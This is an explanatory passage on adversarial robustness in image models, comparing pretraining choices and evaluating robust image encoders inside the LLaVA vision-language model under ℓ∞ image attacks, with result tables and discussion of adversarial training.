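With equal pretraining data, standard backbones do not generally do better than robust ones under long fine-tuning. Robust pretraining improves ResNet-50 and DeiT-S by 10 and 16 points, makes little difference to ConvNeXt-B, and hurts ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B. The standard ConvNeXt-B ranks first because it was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which raised its average from 54.7% to 66.0%. The benchmark includes no robust backbone pretrained on that much data, so it does not test whether robust pretraining would have helped further.

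The headline ranking understates the effect of network size. When only the last layer is trained, robust pretraining helps all three medium-sized networks and hurts both large ones. The tuning procedure may explain part of this difference, since each configuration had 140 minutes of compute for choosing settings such as the learning rate, which allowed fewer trials for the larger networks. A practitioner with a medium-sized network and little compute has good reason to start from a robust model. With enough compute for 50 epochs, a large standard model pretrained on more data is the better choice among those in the benchmark.

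### Robust encoders in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images or describes them. It usually combines a language model with an image encoder, often CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Keeping the encoder fixed while training the rest is fixed-feature transfer on a larger scale, so a robust encoder might protect the whole system.

Malik, Naseer and Khan tested whether adversarial robustness survives transfer in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) by fitting different image encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model whose language part has 7 billion weights. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a constraint that keeps their features close to CLIP's. The AdvXL encoders come from the staged, web-scale training of Wang and colleagues.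 AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had a final stage of adversarial training on ImageNet labels, while AdvXL-CLIP-L learned only from images and captions.

The table gives average scores on two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions and can exceed 100. The last attack column for each task shows scores under a stronger attack, which tries several reference answers and puts extra effort into the images that are hardest to attack.

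| Encoder | Captions (CIDEr): clean | 4/255 | 8/255, strong | Questions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
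| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 25.9% |

Encoder robustness carries over to the text that the system produces. Under perturbations of 4/255, AdvXL-CLIP-L keeps 85% of its clean caption score, while CLIP keeps 10%. On clean images, AdvXL-CLIP-L scores only slightly below CLIP, by about 4 CIDEr points and 3 points of question-answering accuracy. The larger AdvXL-CLIP-H almost matches CLIP on clean captioning, with an average of 100.0.

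Malik and colleagues argue that adversarial pretraining on images with captions matters more than scale alone. The results fit that view, since AdvXL-CLIP-L beats the larger AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, whose final training on ImageNet labels may have removed information useful to a language model. But the comparison has no encoder with large-scale adversarial pretraining on labels alone. The weak ViT-B/16 was smaller and was trained on far less data and without captions, so any of these three differences could explain its scores.

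They also tried adversarial training on LLaVA as a whole, with three-step ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. With standard CLIP, this reduced the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and still left the system with almost no resistance to the strong attack. With AdvXL-CLIP-L, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. On clean images, the caption score fell by 4.0 CIDEr points and question-answering accuracy by 2.5 points.

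Those gains depended on freezing the encoder. When Malik and colleagues let its weights change during adversarial training, the caption score under the strong attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. Robust features can evidently deteriorate even during adversarial training, perhaps because the new images and task are a poor substitute for the huge dataset that produced those features.

All the robust encoders in the comparison were trained against only ℓ∞ attacks, and the captioning and question-answering attacks were also ℓ∞. AdvXL classifiers resist ℓ2 attacks well on ImageNet too, but it is an open question whether that protection extends to a vision-language model's answers.
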